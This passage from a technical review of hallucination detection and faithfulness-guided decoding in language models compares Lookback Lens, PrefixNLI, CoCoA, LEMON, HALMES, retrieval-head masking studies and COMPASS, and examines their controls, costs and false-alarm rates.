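A weak detector can make a large difference because it chooses many times in each response. Suppose a summary is eight chunks long and one of the eight candidates for each chunk is unsupported. The summary would be free of errors 34% of the time with random choice and 67% with the detector. The measured gain on XSum is much smaller, so real candidates are probably harder to tell apart than this calculation assumes.

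Other results suggest that the usual AUROC is a poor predictor of performance in decoding. Matys and colleagues found that detectors trained on summaries scored the same 70.0% on XSum windows whether they used lookback ratios or hidden states, but of the two, only lookback ratios improved XSum summaries in guided decoding. Vectara's entailment model had an AUROC of just 57.1% on windows from summaries, but it was the best guide for decoding on XSum.

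The studies used different classifiers and labels, which could explain part of this. But the two tests also measure different abilities. AUROC compares windows from different articles and different points in a summary, while guided decoding compares candidates for the same point in the same summary. A detector that only recognizes difficult articles would have a good AUROC without helping to choose between candidates. A better test would be to label all eight candidates at a sample of points and measure how often the detector ranks a supported one first.

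#### When every candidate is wrong

Even a perfect detector can't help if none of the eight candidates is supported, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. If each candidate independently has a 0.9 probability of being unsupported, the probability that all eight are unsupported is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If each has a probability of 0.5, this falls to about 0.4%.

Real candidates are not independent, because the same model writes all eight from the same text. Suppose that at 80% of points the model has misread the source and every candidate fails, while at the other 20% each candidate fails half the time. The average failure rate is still 0.9, but all eight candidates fail together at about 80% of points. Sampling more candidates would hardly help, since most of these failures come from points where the model never produces a supported continuation.

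The algorithm also can't revise a chunk after appending it, so every later candidate has to continue from that text. If a chunk ends with "earning an estimated", the next one has to supply a figure even if the source gives none.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses it with scores that combine the model's probabilities with internal signals of factual support. The scores accumulate from step to step, so a continuation that starts well can still lose to another later. The Lookback Lens method, in contrast, uses the model's probabilities to draw candidates but not to choose among them. *Look Before You Leap* targets factual errors in general, and its tests include TruthfulQA, which has no source documents.

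### Is the improvement due to the detector?

Unlike greedy decoding, guided decoding samples its text and uses a detector to choose between samples. To separate the effects of these two differences, we would need a control that picks at random from the same eight candidates, but the main results don't include one. Cho and colleagues included random choice in their later work on images, so their gain is easier to interpret.

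On XSum, this omission probably makes the Lookback Lens look less effective than it is. *Faithfulness-aware Decoding Strategies For Abstractive Summarization* compared common decoding methods and found that nucleus sampling produced the least faithful summaries. Chuang and colleagues generate their candidates with nucleus sampling at a fairly high temperature, so a random choice among them might score below the 49.0% for greedy decoding. The weaker detectors' scores of 44 to 49% in the main test are consistent with this. If random choice scored 45%, the detector's real contribution would be almost 14 points instead of 9.6.

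On Natural Questions, the omission probably has the opposite effect. Every detector beat greedy decoding there, including some that had done little better than chance on new tasks, so choosing a continuation at random might beat it too. Matys and colleagues also found that a Lookback Lens trained on summaries performed close to chance on questions, which makes it less likely that the detector caused the gain.

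Another concern is that GPT-4o judged both the training data and the XSum results, using the same prompt. If GPT-4o tends to flag a certain kind of harmless sentence, the detector can learn to avoid such sentences and improve the score without reducing hallucination. This can't easily explain the whole gain, because the hidden-state classifiers learned from the same labels and didn't improve the XSum score. Vectara's model also did as well as the Lookback Lens without learning from these labels. Still, a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

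Each score also comes from a single run. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, results may vary because of random sampling and because GPT-4o's verdicts aren't fully repeatable. The standard errors above account for the choice of articles and questions and for some of the randomness in sampling, but not for systematic errors by the judge.

A summary can become more faithful by including less information. In the Beyoncé example, the guided summary avoids the false total by giving no total. Chuang and colleagues didn't measure how much of each article's content the XSum summaries covered. The unchanged quality rating on MT-Bench suggests that guidance doesn't make text worse in general, but that rating comes from a different task.

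### The cost of sampling, and a return to single tokens

Guided decoding took 20 to 30 seconds per example with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model, on Nvidia A6000 and V100 graphics processors. At 25 seconds each, the 1,000 XSum summaries would take about seven hours on one processor. Nearly all of this time is spent generating text, since the classifier only computes a weighted sum. For a 256-token response, the model makes 32 choices and samples 2,048 tokens, of which it discards seven-eighths. A processor can generate the eight candidates in parallel, so guided decoding needn't take eight times as long as ordinary decoding, but it still requires much more computation. Chuang and colleagues call the method preliminary and suggest that changing the attention directly could be faster.

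*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a general move from choosing single tokens toward controlling longer sequences. Lookback-ratio guidance fits this trend, but some recent methods for keeping text faithful to a source work on single tokens again. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for example, adds a bonus to the scores of tokens that the source supports before the model picks one.

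Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, guide each token with an entailment model. This is possible because an entailment model reads the candidate text itself, so its score can differ from one next token to another. Ordinary entailment models expect complete sentences, so the team trained one with a billion parameters to judge unfinished text. It estimates the probability $p$ that the text so far, including the candidate token, could still become a supported statement. If $p$ is below 0.5, the system lowers the token's score $\ell$ (the value that goes into the softmax) before the language model chooses:

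$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, the token's weight falls to a quarter. Tokens with $p$ above 0.5 keep their original scores, so the method changes nothing when there is no sign of an error. Lookback Lens, by contrast, always picks the highest-scoring chunk, even if all eight are fine.

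Harary and colleagues tested this on 2,500 articles each from XSum and CNN/DM, using Llama 3 models of three sizes. The table gives the average percentage of a summary's sentences that the source supports, according to a separate 7B entailment model.

| Model | XSum, unguided | XSum, guided | CNN/DM, unguided | CNN/DM, guided | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
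| 3B | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| 8B | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

The gains are many times larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.6 points. They cannot be compared with those of the Lookback Lens, because Chuang and colleagues counted a summary as correct only if all of it was supported. The times are not comparable either, because they come from a faster processor, an Nvidia A100. But guidance slows the larger models only modestly. On XSum, the 8B model takes about 1.4 times as long with guidance as without it. The entailment model is small, and it can reuse its computations for the text that the candidates share.

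Two other methods did less well with the 1B model on XSum. An earlier approach completes the whole summary for each candidate token, then scores the result with an entailment model. It reached 70.9% but took 114 seconds per summary. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the source and boosts tokens the source makes more likely. It reached 70.1% in 13 seconds.

Harary and colleagues also found that the summaries' fluency hardly changed. Overlap with human-written reference summaries stayed about the same or rose slightly on CNN/DM, but fell slightly on XSum. They note that XSum's reference summaries often contain facts missing from the article, so a more faithful summary can match them less closely.

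The entailment model's F1 for unsupported text was only 48% on unfinished sentences from RAGTruth summaries. This supports the idea that an unreliable detector can still be useful when it is applied many times in each response. The method considers only the tokens to which the language model assigns the highest probabilities. Like guidance by lookback ratios, it therefore can't recover a correct detail to which the model assigns almost no probability.

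## What else can a detector's score trigger, and what does monitoring cost?

Guided decoding with the Lookback Lens samples eight chunks for every one it keeps, even where the model would have made no mistake. Other designs use less computation by sampling alternatives only where the model is uncertain, stopping a response when its score gets too bad, or changing the decoding method only while a detector flags a problem. All of these need access to the model's internals. Detectors that use attention also need the attention weights, which fast attention code normally doesn't return.

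### Ranking spans by disagreement between layers

In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) introduced CoCoA, a decoding method that needs no trained detector. They hypothesized that a model retrieves facts mainly in its middle layers, and that its hidden states change more from layer to layer when retrieval fails.

For each candidate span $S$, CoCoA averages the hidden states of the span's tokens at every middle layer $j$, which gives one vector $H_{S,j}$ per layer. It then measures how much neighbouring layers disagree:

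$$D(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\big(1-\cos(H_{S,j},H_{S,j+1})\big)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last middle layers, and $N$ is the number of middle layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a span that barely changes between layers scores close to 0. The middle layers are roughly the middle third, which means layers 10 to 21 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. A second version of the measure compares each middle layer with the final layer.

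CoCoA picks the span with the highest value of

$$\log p(S) - \alpha D(S)$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability the model gives the span and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The version that Subbalakshmi and colleagues prefer uses $\log p(S)\,[1+\alpha D(S)]$, which penalizes improbable spans more heavily. Suppose one span has a probability of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.4, and another has 0.25 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the second formula gives −1.69 for the first span and −1.52 for the second, so CoCoA picks the second although it is less probable.

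CoCoA compares spans only where at least two possible next tokens have probabilities close to the highest one, and uses greedy decoding everywhere else. This keeps it fast, at 17.4 milliseconds per token with Llama-3-8B, compared with 13.2 for greedy decoding. But it therefore can't correct an error where one token is much more probable than the rest.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, in percent. The combined score is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share.

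| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Answered "no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.0 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 13.5 |
| CoCoA without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$) | 76.3 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| CoCoA ($\alpha = 1$) | 80.0 | 62.8 | 50.2 | 22.1 |

The middle row is a useful control, similar to the one missing from the main Lookback Lens results. About 10 of the 14 points gained in truthfulness come from choosing the most probable span instead of the most probable token, without using the disagreement signal. Refusals to comment also count as truthful. Excluding refusals, the truthful share is 60.7% for greedy decoding, 71.9% without the penalty and 73.7% with it. The penalty's clearer benefit is raising the share of these answers that are informative, from 72.2% to 82.6%.

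TruthfulQA has no source documents, and CoCoA's gains are smaller when there is a source. The truthfulness of Llama-3-8B's summaries, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 73.1% to 76.9% on XSum and from 73.0% to 74.3% on a set of dialogues. With 1,000 examples each, the second gain could easily be noise. On Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-14B, truthfulness fell from 89.8% to 89.0%, though more answers matched the reference exactly. So the evidence that CoCoA reduces contextual hallucination is much weaker than the evidence that it helps with questions answered from memory.

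### Stopping the response

LEMON, the detector that transfers between models by ignoring the order of their heads, scores a response while the model is writing it, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues also use it to stop generation. The system halts the first time LEMON's confidence falls below a chosen threshold, and the user gets only the text before the flagged part.

To evaluate this, they measure *token coverage*, the average share of each response that reaches the user, and *selective risk*, the share of the delivered text that is hallucinated. Suppose two responses are each ten chunks long. The first contains one hallucinated chunk, and the system delivers all of it. The second contains three, all among its last four chunks, and the system stops it after the sixth. Token coverage is the average of 100% and 60%, or 80%. One of the 16 delivered chunks is hallucinated, so the risk is about 6%.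 Without halting, coverage would be 100%, and four of the 20 delivered chunks would be hallucinated, a risk of 20%.

With a stricter threshold, the system delivers less text, but if the detector is good, a smaller share of that text is hallucinated. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At 100% coverage, the risk equals the model's ordinary hallucination rate. The area under the curve is roughly the average risk across all coverage levels, so a smaller area is better.

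LEMON's area averages 8.9 across six unseen models and three RAGTruth tasks, compared with 12.3 for token probabilities. It is lower in 17 of the 18 model-task combinations and equal in the other. Bar-Shalom and colleagues highlight question answering with Llama-2-13B, where withholding 10% of the text cuts the hallucination rate by more than 43% and leaves 73% of the responses intact.

The average combines very different results across models. For the three models with human labels, the area averages 4.3 for LEMON and 8.1 for token probabilities. For the three with labels from Qwen2.5-32B, the averages are 13.6 and 16.5. The area rises with the hallucination rate, so the higher figures don't mean that LEMON works worse on those models, but its relative advantage is also smaller there. Qwen tends to flag supported text, which could explain part of both differences.

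Halting may also look more effective than it is because hallucinations cluster toward the end of a response, so any rule that cuts responses short tends to lower the risk, even if it ignores their content. A fair control would stop every response after the same fraction of its length. The published comparison is only with token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from LEMON's ability to detect hallucinations and how much from shorter responses.

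Halting generation requires a short delay before text is shown. LEMON scores tokens in groups of eight, so the system has to hold back each group until LEMON has scored it, or the reader will see the error before generation stops.

### Intervening only when the detector fires

Contrastive decoding for vision-language models runs the model twice at each step, once with the real input and once with a distorted version, such as a blurred image. It then adjusts each possible token's score $\ell$ before the softmax:

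$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{real}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{distorted}}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and "dog" scores 5 with either image, while "cat" scores 4.5 with the real image and 2 with the distorted one. The adjusted scores are 5 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", so the method favours the word whose score depends on the image.

Methods usually make this adjustment at every step, which can spoil text that was already correct. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to switch it on and off. The detector is a small neural network that processes attention features from a window of recent tokens. These features include each head's attention to the image, average attention to the prompt and to the generated text, the ratio of generated-text attention to image attention, and how widely the attention is spread. The adjustment starts when the risk score stays above a high threshold for a set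 number of steps, and stops when the score stays below a lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching.

HALMES is designed to detect the risk of a hallucination before it appears. Hu and colleagues generated descriptions of 5,000 images and used an automatic check to find nouns for objects that weren't there. They trained the detector on the text before each noun, labelled by whether the noun was hallucinated. Its AUROC is 91% for both Qwen3VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. These figures may be partly inflated, because the team discarded supported nouns that came after the first hallucinated one in a description. The remaining supported nouns therefore tend to come earlier, so the detector could learn to associate late positions with hallucination.

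HALMES applies the adjustment at about 70% of steps, which isn't very selective. To test whether the timing matters, Hu and colleagues compared HALMES with applying the adjustment at a random 70% of steps. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over five contrastive methods on 100 images.

| When the adjustment applies | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
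|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5 | 37.0 | 38.8 |
| Every step | 13.1 | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| Random 70% of steps | 14.6 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| When HALMES fires (about 70%) | 12.3 | 32.4 | 44.8 |

Intervening at random times gives no benefit over leaving the model alone, so the detector seems to contribute. With 500 images, HALMES also lowered both hallucination measures for all five contrastive methods on both models. But with Qwen3VL-8B, ordinary beam search produced a hallucinated object in 30.8% of descriptions, about the same as the HALMES versions (29.0 to 31.8%). HALMES did better on the share of object mentions that were hallucinated, at about 11% compared with 13%. Results on a second benchmark, AMBER, were mixed.

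Many of the detector's alarms must also be false. Without intervention, about 37% of the descriptions contained a hallucinated object. HALMES fires at about 70% of steps, so if all the descriptions are equally long, nearly half of its alarms must fall on descriptions without a hallucinated object, even if it fires at every step of the others. False alarms matter less for contrastive decoding than for halting, because an unnecessary adjustment often leaves the text just as good. Hu and colleagues found that HALMES rescued around 60% of the outputs that constant adjustment had made worse, though it also spoiled some that constant adjustment had improved.

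### Access and labels

Every method in this section needs the model's hidden states or attention weights, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. A separate open model can process the finished text instead, as in the observer methods described earlier, but running this second model adds computation.

The methods differ more in the labels they need. CoCoA needs no labels, although someone has to choose $\alpha$. HALMES and the Lookback Lens normally need a new detector, and so new labels, for each model. When Hu and colleagues swapped the Qwen and InternVL detectors, the false-alarm rate rose from 13–20% to about 34%. LEMON needs labelled responses only from other models.

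### Getting the attention weights

Modern inference software computes attention with fused kernels, which are GPU programs that combine several steps into one. These kernels process tokens in blocks and return each head's weighted sum of value vectors, but not the individual attention weights, because writing those to memory would take up much of the time that fusing saves. A monitor that needs the weights has to use a slower "eager" version, which stores them in memory.

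Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured how much time monitoring adds when running Llama-2-13B. Of the two LEMON versions, the better hallucination detector added 2.6 milliseconds to each step, or about 6%, and the other added about 8%. Running the detector's network took only 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds. The rest was spent extracting the attention weights and updating the graph of links between tokens. Speeding up attention extraction would therefore save much more time than speeding up the network.

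These timings come from a single RAGTruth question, so they don't show how the overhead varies. It probably grows with input length, because both the attention weights and the graph get larger. The percentage overhead could also differ on a server that handles many requests at once.

### Avoiding stored attention maps

Storing all the attention weights quickly becomes impractical. For a 4,000-token prompt, Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads produce over 16 billion weights, which take up about 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. A lookback detector uses only the weights from the steps that generate the answer, which take up about 2.2 gigabytes for a 256-token answer to the same prompt. The system can therefore process the prompt with a fast kernel and switch to a slower one that returns the weights during generation.

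Many detectors don't need even that much, because they use only totals. To compute the visual lookback score of Cho and colleagues, for instance, a program can add each layer's attention on the image to a running sum as soon as the model computes it, then discard that layer's attention weights, so that only one number remains at the end of the step. The score for a whole answer is a weighted average over its tokens, so it requires only two more running sums, one for the weighted token scores and one for the token weights.

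The Lookback Lens can't average over heads because its classifier gives each one a separate coefficient. But it needs only one running sum per head for each chunk, and 1,024 sums take up a few kilobytes. LEMON needs more memory because it uses individual links between tokens.

A detector that needs only attention totals could in principle keep the fast kernel. A program could add one extra entry to every value vector, set to 1 for source tokens and 0 for generated ones. The kernel's weighted sum of those entries would then be exactly the source's share of the head's attention. As shown earlier, the lookback ratio depends only on that share and the lengths of the source and the answer so far, so the detector could compute it without the individual weights.

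### Sliding windows and linear attention

Some models limit certain layers to a sliding window, so each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. The original lookback formula is misleading in these layers. Suppose a head with a 1,000-token window spreads its attention evenly, after a 4,000-token source and 200 generated tokens. The window covers the last 800 source tokens, which get 0.8 of the attention. The original formula averages this over all 4,000 source tokens, which gives a lookback ratio of 0.17. Averaging over only the 800 source tokens in the window gives 0.5, the right value for an even spread. Once the answer is longer than the window, the window contains no source tokens and the ratio is zero, whether or not the source supports the text.

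Linear attention removes the weights altogether. Instead of keeping a key and a value for every earlier token, a layer keeps a table of numbers, $S_t$, whose size never changes. In the simplified version that Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, use for their experiments, the update is

$$S_t = \text{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

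where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the new token's key and value, and $a_t$ sets how quickly each part of the old table fades. It is possible to work backwards and calculate how much each earlier token contributes, but these contributions can be negative and needn't sum to 1. A lookback ratio built from them wouldn't have its usual meaning.

Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and only the other 24 have ordinary attention weights. They estimate that this mixture needs about 24 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens, compared with roughly 2,600 if every layer stored keys and values in the ordinary way. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use such designs.

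Twenty-four layers could still be enough for a detector, since four middle layers provided most of the signal in Llama 2. Interpreting the ratio is harder, because the linear layers can pass on information from the source without this being reflected in any attention weight. A low ratio in the remaining layers is therefore weaker evidence that the model isn't using the source.

Those remaining layers in Kimi K3 also have a gate that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing. The attention weights still sum to 1, so a head can have a high lookback ratio while contributing little. Gates can change the weights too. Rizwan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gate cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. The Lookback Lens counts that token as context, so such a change could shift its ratios for reasons unrelated to the source's content.

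HALMES provides some evidence that attention remains useful in models that combine linear and full attention. After retraining, its detector had an AUROC of 88% on one such model, Qwen3.5-9B.

### How many alarms are false?

Suppose 5% of a model's chunks are unsupported, and the detector performs as HALMES did on Qwen3VL-8B, where it flagged about 86% of hallucination-prone passages and 13% of normal ones. Out of 1,000 chunks, the detector would flag about 43 of the 50 unsupported chunks and 124 of the 950 supported ones. Only 43 of the 167 flagged chunks, or 26%, would be unsupported.

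The result depends heavily on how common hallucinations are:

| Unsupported chunks per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 172 | 104 | 62% |
| 50 | 43 | 124 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 129 | 6% |

As models improve, the same detector therefore becomes less useful as an alarm, even if its AUROC stays the same. The Lookback Lens had a lower AUROC, 66%, for windows on a new task. A detector with that AUROC and the same 13% false-alarm rate would catch only about 29% of unsupported chunks, assuming its scores for supported and unsupported chunks follow bell curves of equal width. If 5% of chunks were unsupported, about one flag in nine would be correct.

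False alarms add up over a response. A 256-token answer has 32 chunks of eight tokens. If every chunk is supported and each has an independent 13% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is $0.87^{32}$, or about 1%. A system that halted at the first alarm would cut short nearly every correct answer of that length. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, which helps somewhat, but delivering about 85% of correct answers whole would still require a false-alarm rate of around 0.5% per chunk. At that setting, the detector would miss many more errors.

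## Does attending less to the source cause the hallucination?

The source clearly affects whether a model gets a fact right. When researchers block the information that attention heads pass on from the relevant passage, models state far fewer supported facts. It is much less clear that low attention *weights* on the source cause hallucination, or that raising those weights prevents it.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

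1. The lookback ratio predicts hallucination.
2. Models need certain attention heads to copy facts from the source.
3. Raising attention to the source reduces hallucination.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a head's attention can correlate with hallucination without contributing to it. Once a model has started writing an invented detail, some heads that help keep the sentence grammatical may attend to that detail, which lowers their lookback ratios. Removing those heads wouldn't make the model more or less faithful. The second claim doesn't imply the third, because a model can depend on a head that wouldn't help more if its attention were increased. For example, if a head already puts 0.9 of its weight on the right word, raising this to 0.95 will hardly change its output.

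A detector that predicts hallucinations from hidden states may not provide a way to correct them. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), researchers pushed the hidden states of seven models along the directions their hallucination detectors had learned. They tried six strengths per model, and none of the 42 combinations turned a single hallucinated answer into a correct one. The directions may only correlate with hallucination, or pushing one layer at one position may be too crude, and the experiments can't distinguish these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues' steering did change how much unsupported text a model wrote, but we can't predict which outcome to expect from a detector's accuracy alone.

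### Heads that copy from the source

The best evidence for the second claim comes from retrieval heads, which find relevant tokens in the input and copy them into the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. For example, one hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

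A head gets credit for a token if the model generates a word from the hidden sentence while the head puts its largest weight on that same word in the source. With $k$ for the tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ for those credited to head $h$, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of up to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only about 3 to 6% of heads in each model qualified.

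Masking these heads removes their effect on the output. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, models tended to give incomplete answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. When more were masked, they gave fluent but made-up answers, such as recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

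Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more ordinary questions about recent news articles, cutting Mistral-7B's F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported settings. Masking random heads made no significant difference. When Mistral-7B answered directly from memory, masking either kind of head made little difference.

Models sometimes failed even without masking. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, a common attention sink. When it extracted the wrong information, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. The Lookback Lens counts both the first token and the wrong passage as context, so a retrieval head could have a high lookback ratio during either kind of failure.

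### Replication in newer models

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found that retrieval heads made up 4 to 9% of all heads in Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. The models had to recall a random five-character passphrase from a long text. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 lowered recall from 100% to 0%, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5 lowered it from 100% to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads left recall at 100% in both models.

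Random heads can come from different layers than retrieval heads, so this comparison partly mixes the effect of the head with that of the layer. Another of Bayram's experiments avoids this by comparing heads in the same layers. It disables some of the query and key entries that determine where a head attends, choosing those that encode position over long distances. Zeroing 16 of the 128 entries in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads lowered recall to 88.5%, while the same change to other heads in the same layers had no effect. Zeroing 32 entries lowered recall to 18%, compared with 98% when the 32 entries were chosen at random. This experiment is also a closer test of the lookback hypothesis, because it interferes with the heads' attention without deleting their whole output.

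Qwen2.5's remaining 58% suggests either that other heads can also copy or that the detection method missed some retrieval heads. Bayram compared two detection methods and found that, of the heads at least one method selected, both selected 47% in OLMo-2 but only 22% in Qwen2.5. It is therefore safer to say that models need some such group of heads than to treat any particular list as definitive.

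The role of retrieval heads is also less clear in tasks that require more than finding one fact. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), removing heads that gather information from many places lowered accuracy on counting and similar tasks only somewhat more than removing random heads did, and not consistently. The models were right only 13 to 29% of the time before any heads were removed, so accuracy had little room to fall. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes broader damage from removing retrieval heads, after which models lose track of names, formatting instructions and their own reasoning.

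### Copying heads and stored knowledge

A model can also hallucinate because it relies too much on what it learned in training. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and seems to store much of this knowledge. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that contextual hallucinations occur when the model makes too little use of what its copying heads retrieve, while feed-forward networks in later layers add too much stored knowledge.

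A copying head has parameters that tend to raise the probability of whatever token it attends to. Copying heads are defined by their learned matrices and retrieval heads by their behaviour on a test, so the two groups may differ.

Sun and colleagues measured the two influences separately:

- The *external context score* takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most, averages their final-layer hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity with the generated token's hidden state.
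- The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's next-token probabilities.

In Llama-2-7B's responses to RAGTruth prompts, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower external context scores when the response contained a hallucination. The scores aren't independent, though, because each one uses the same hidden state for the generated token. If an invented word has little in common with the source, the score can fall for nearly every head, wherever the heads attend. The later feed-forward networks had higher parametric knowledge scores in hallucinated responses, as expected.

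ReDeEP combines the two scores into a detector. Its best AUROC on RAGTruth was 75% for Llama-2-7B, 82% for Llama-2-13B and 75% for Llama-3-8B. RAGLens, the later detector based on hidden states, scored higher on both Llama 2 models.

#### The noise experiment

To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers before the softmax, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on the text. As a control, for each copying head, they did the same to the nearest other head in the same layer. The model assigned significantly lower probability to truthful responses when the copying heads were disrupted than when the control heads were.

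In a similar test, they multiplied the output of each of the five feed-forward networks most strongly linked to hallucination by ten. This also did more damage than the same change in nearby layers.

The matched controls are a strength because they rule out the possibility that any head in those layers would have had the same effect. But the experiment measured the probability of text already known to be truthful, not the number of hallucinations, and a correct answer can become less probable without the model writing a false one. Random scores also disrupt a head's attention to the generated text, so the experiment doesn't isolate attention to the source.

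#### Attending to the right passage

Sun and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2-7B attends to the relevant part of the source when it hallucinates. They split each source into passages, found the one that received the most attention while the model was writing a hallucinated span, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage contained the information that exposed the error. GPT-4o judged that it did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model more often loses information after its attention heads have attended to it than fails to attend to it at all.

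This test is lenient, because a head can attend to the right passage but the wrong words in it. In the 3D ultrasound example, the model confused two week ranges from the same short piece of advice. Even so, if the right passage already gets the most attention in three-quarters of hallucinations, increasing attention to the whole source isn't an obvious remedy.

Sun and colleagues' own remedy acts later in the computation. When their detector flags a token, they multiply the outputs of the copying heads by a number above 1 and those of the feed-forward networks by a number below 1. In paired comparisons, GPT-4o judged that this reduced hallucination somewhat. Because they make both changes together, we can't tell how much the copying heads contributed.

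### Does the Lookback Lens rely on retrieval heads?

If the heads with the largest coefficients in the Lookback Lens were mostly retrieval heads, the first two claims would be closely linked. A limited search turned up no study that checks this, although the check would be fairly easy. Chuang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Wu and colleagues scored the heads of its base model, Llama-2-7B. The two sets of heads should be comparable, because Wu and colleagues also found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and those of its fine-tuned variants.

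Suppose 50 of the 1,024 heads are retrieval heads, and we take the 100 heads with the largest coefficients. By chance, about five of those 100 would be retrieval heads. Finding 30 would suggest that the detector relies partly on the copying mechanism, while finding six would suggest that it mostly uses something else. Coefficients depend on how the heads correlate with one another, so it would also help to compare retrieval scores with how well each head predicts hallucination by itself.

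The existing evidence is indirect. In ReDeEP, the heads whose external context scores were most closely related to hallucination tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 on two measures. These correlations are moderate, and the external context score is a different attention feature from the lookback ratio. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* reports that a small group of heads in Llama-3.1-70B provides most of the signal in a modified lookback ratio. Retrieval heads are also few, but the two groups may not overlap at all.

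### Steering attention toward the source

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested the third claim more directly by raising attention to the source while the model writes. It first computes each head's share of attention on the supplied passage, $s$, and converts it to $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. The question and the generated text count as outside the source. A classifier made of many decision trees then estimates the risk of hallucination from how these values have changed over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens.

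If the risk is above a threshold, a feedback controller sets the strength of the intervention, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. COMPASS adds a boost $b$ to the selected heads' attention scores for every source token, before the softmax. The new share $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = e^{b}\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For example, a boost of 1 raises a share of 0.6 to 0.80. The lookback ratio rises too, from 0.13 to 0.29 in the earlier example of a 100-token source and ten generated tokens. But every source token gets the same boost, so each head divides its attention within the source in the same proportions as before. COMPASS therefore can't directly redirect a head from the wrong sentence to the right one.

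The size of the boost is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. The main formula divides a total boost of at most 1 among the 16 selected heads in each layer, which averages at most about 0.06 per head. That would raise an attention share of 0.6 to only 0.61. Elsewhere in the paper, each selected head gets the full boost.

COMPASS's choice of heads is also puzzling. Its abstract describes adjusting heads that make too little use of the source, but the algorithm favours heads that already attend to the source more than others in their layer. It combines this preference with each head's importance to the classifier. This importance score has no sign, so COMPASS could increase a head's attention to the source even if more attention there predicts hallucination.

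The table shows the classifier's AUROC and the reported changes in output.

| Model | Dataset | Classifier AUROC, % | Drop in hallucination rate, points | Change in unsupported spans per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 83.9 | 4.2 | −14.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | XSum | 95.3 | 2.8 | −11.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RAGTruth | 78.9 | 3.1 | −16.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HaluEval | 88.6 | 5.8 | −13.8% |
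| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 85.8 | 4.2 | −18.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 87.3 | 5.8 | −22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 91.2 | 4.9 | −20.1% |

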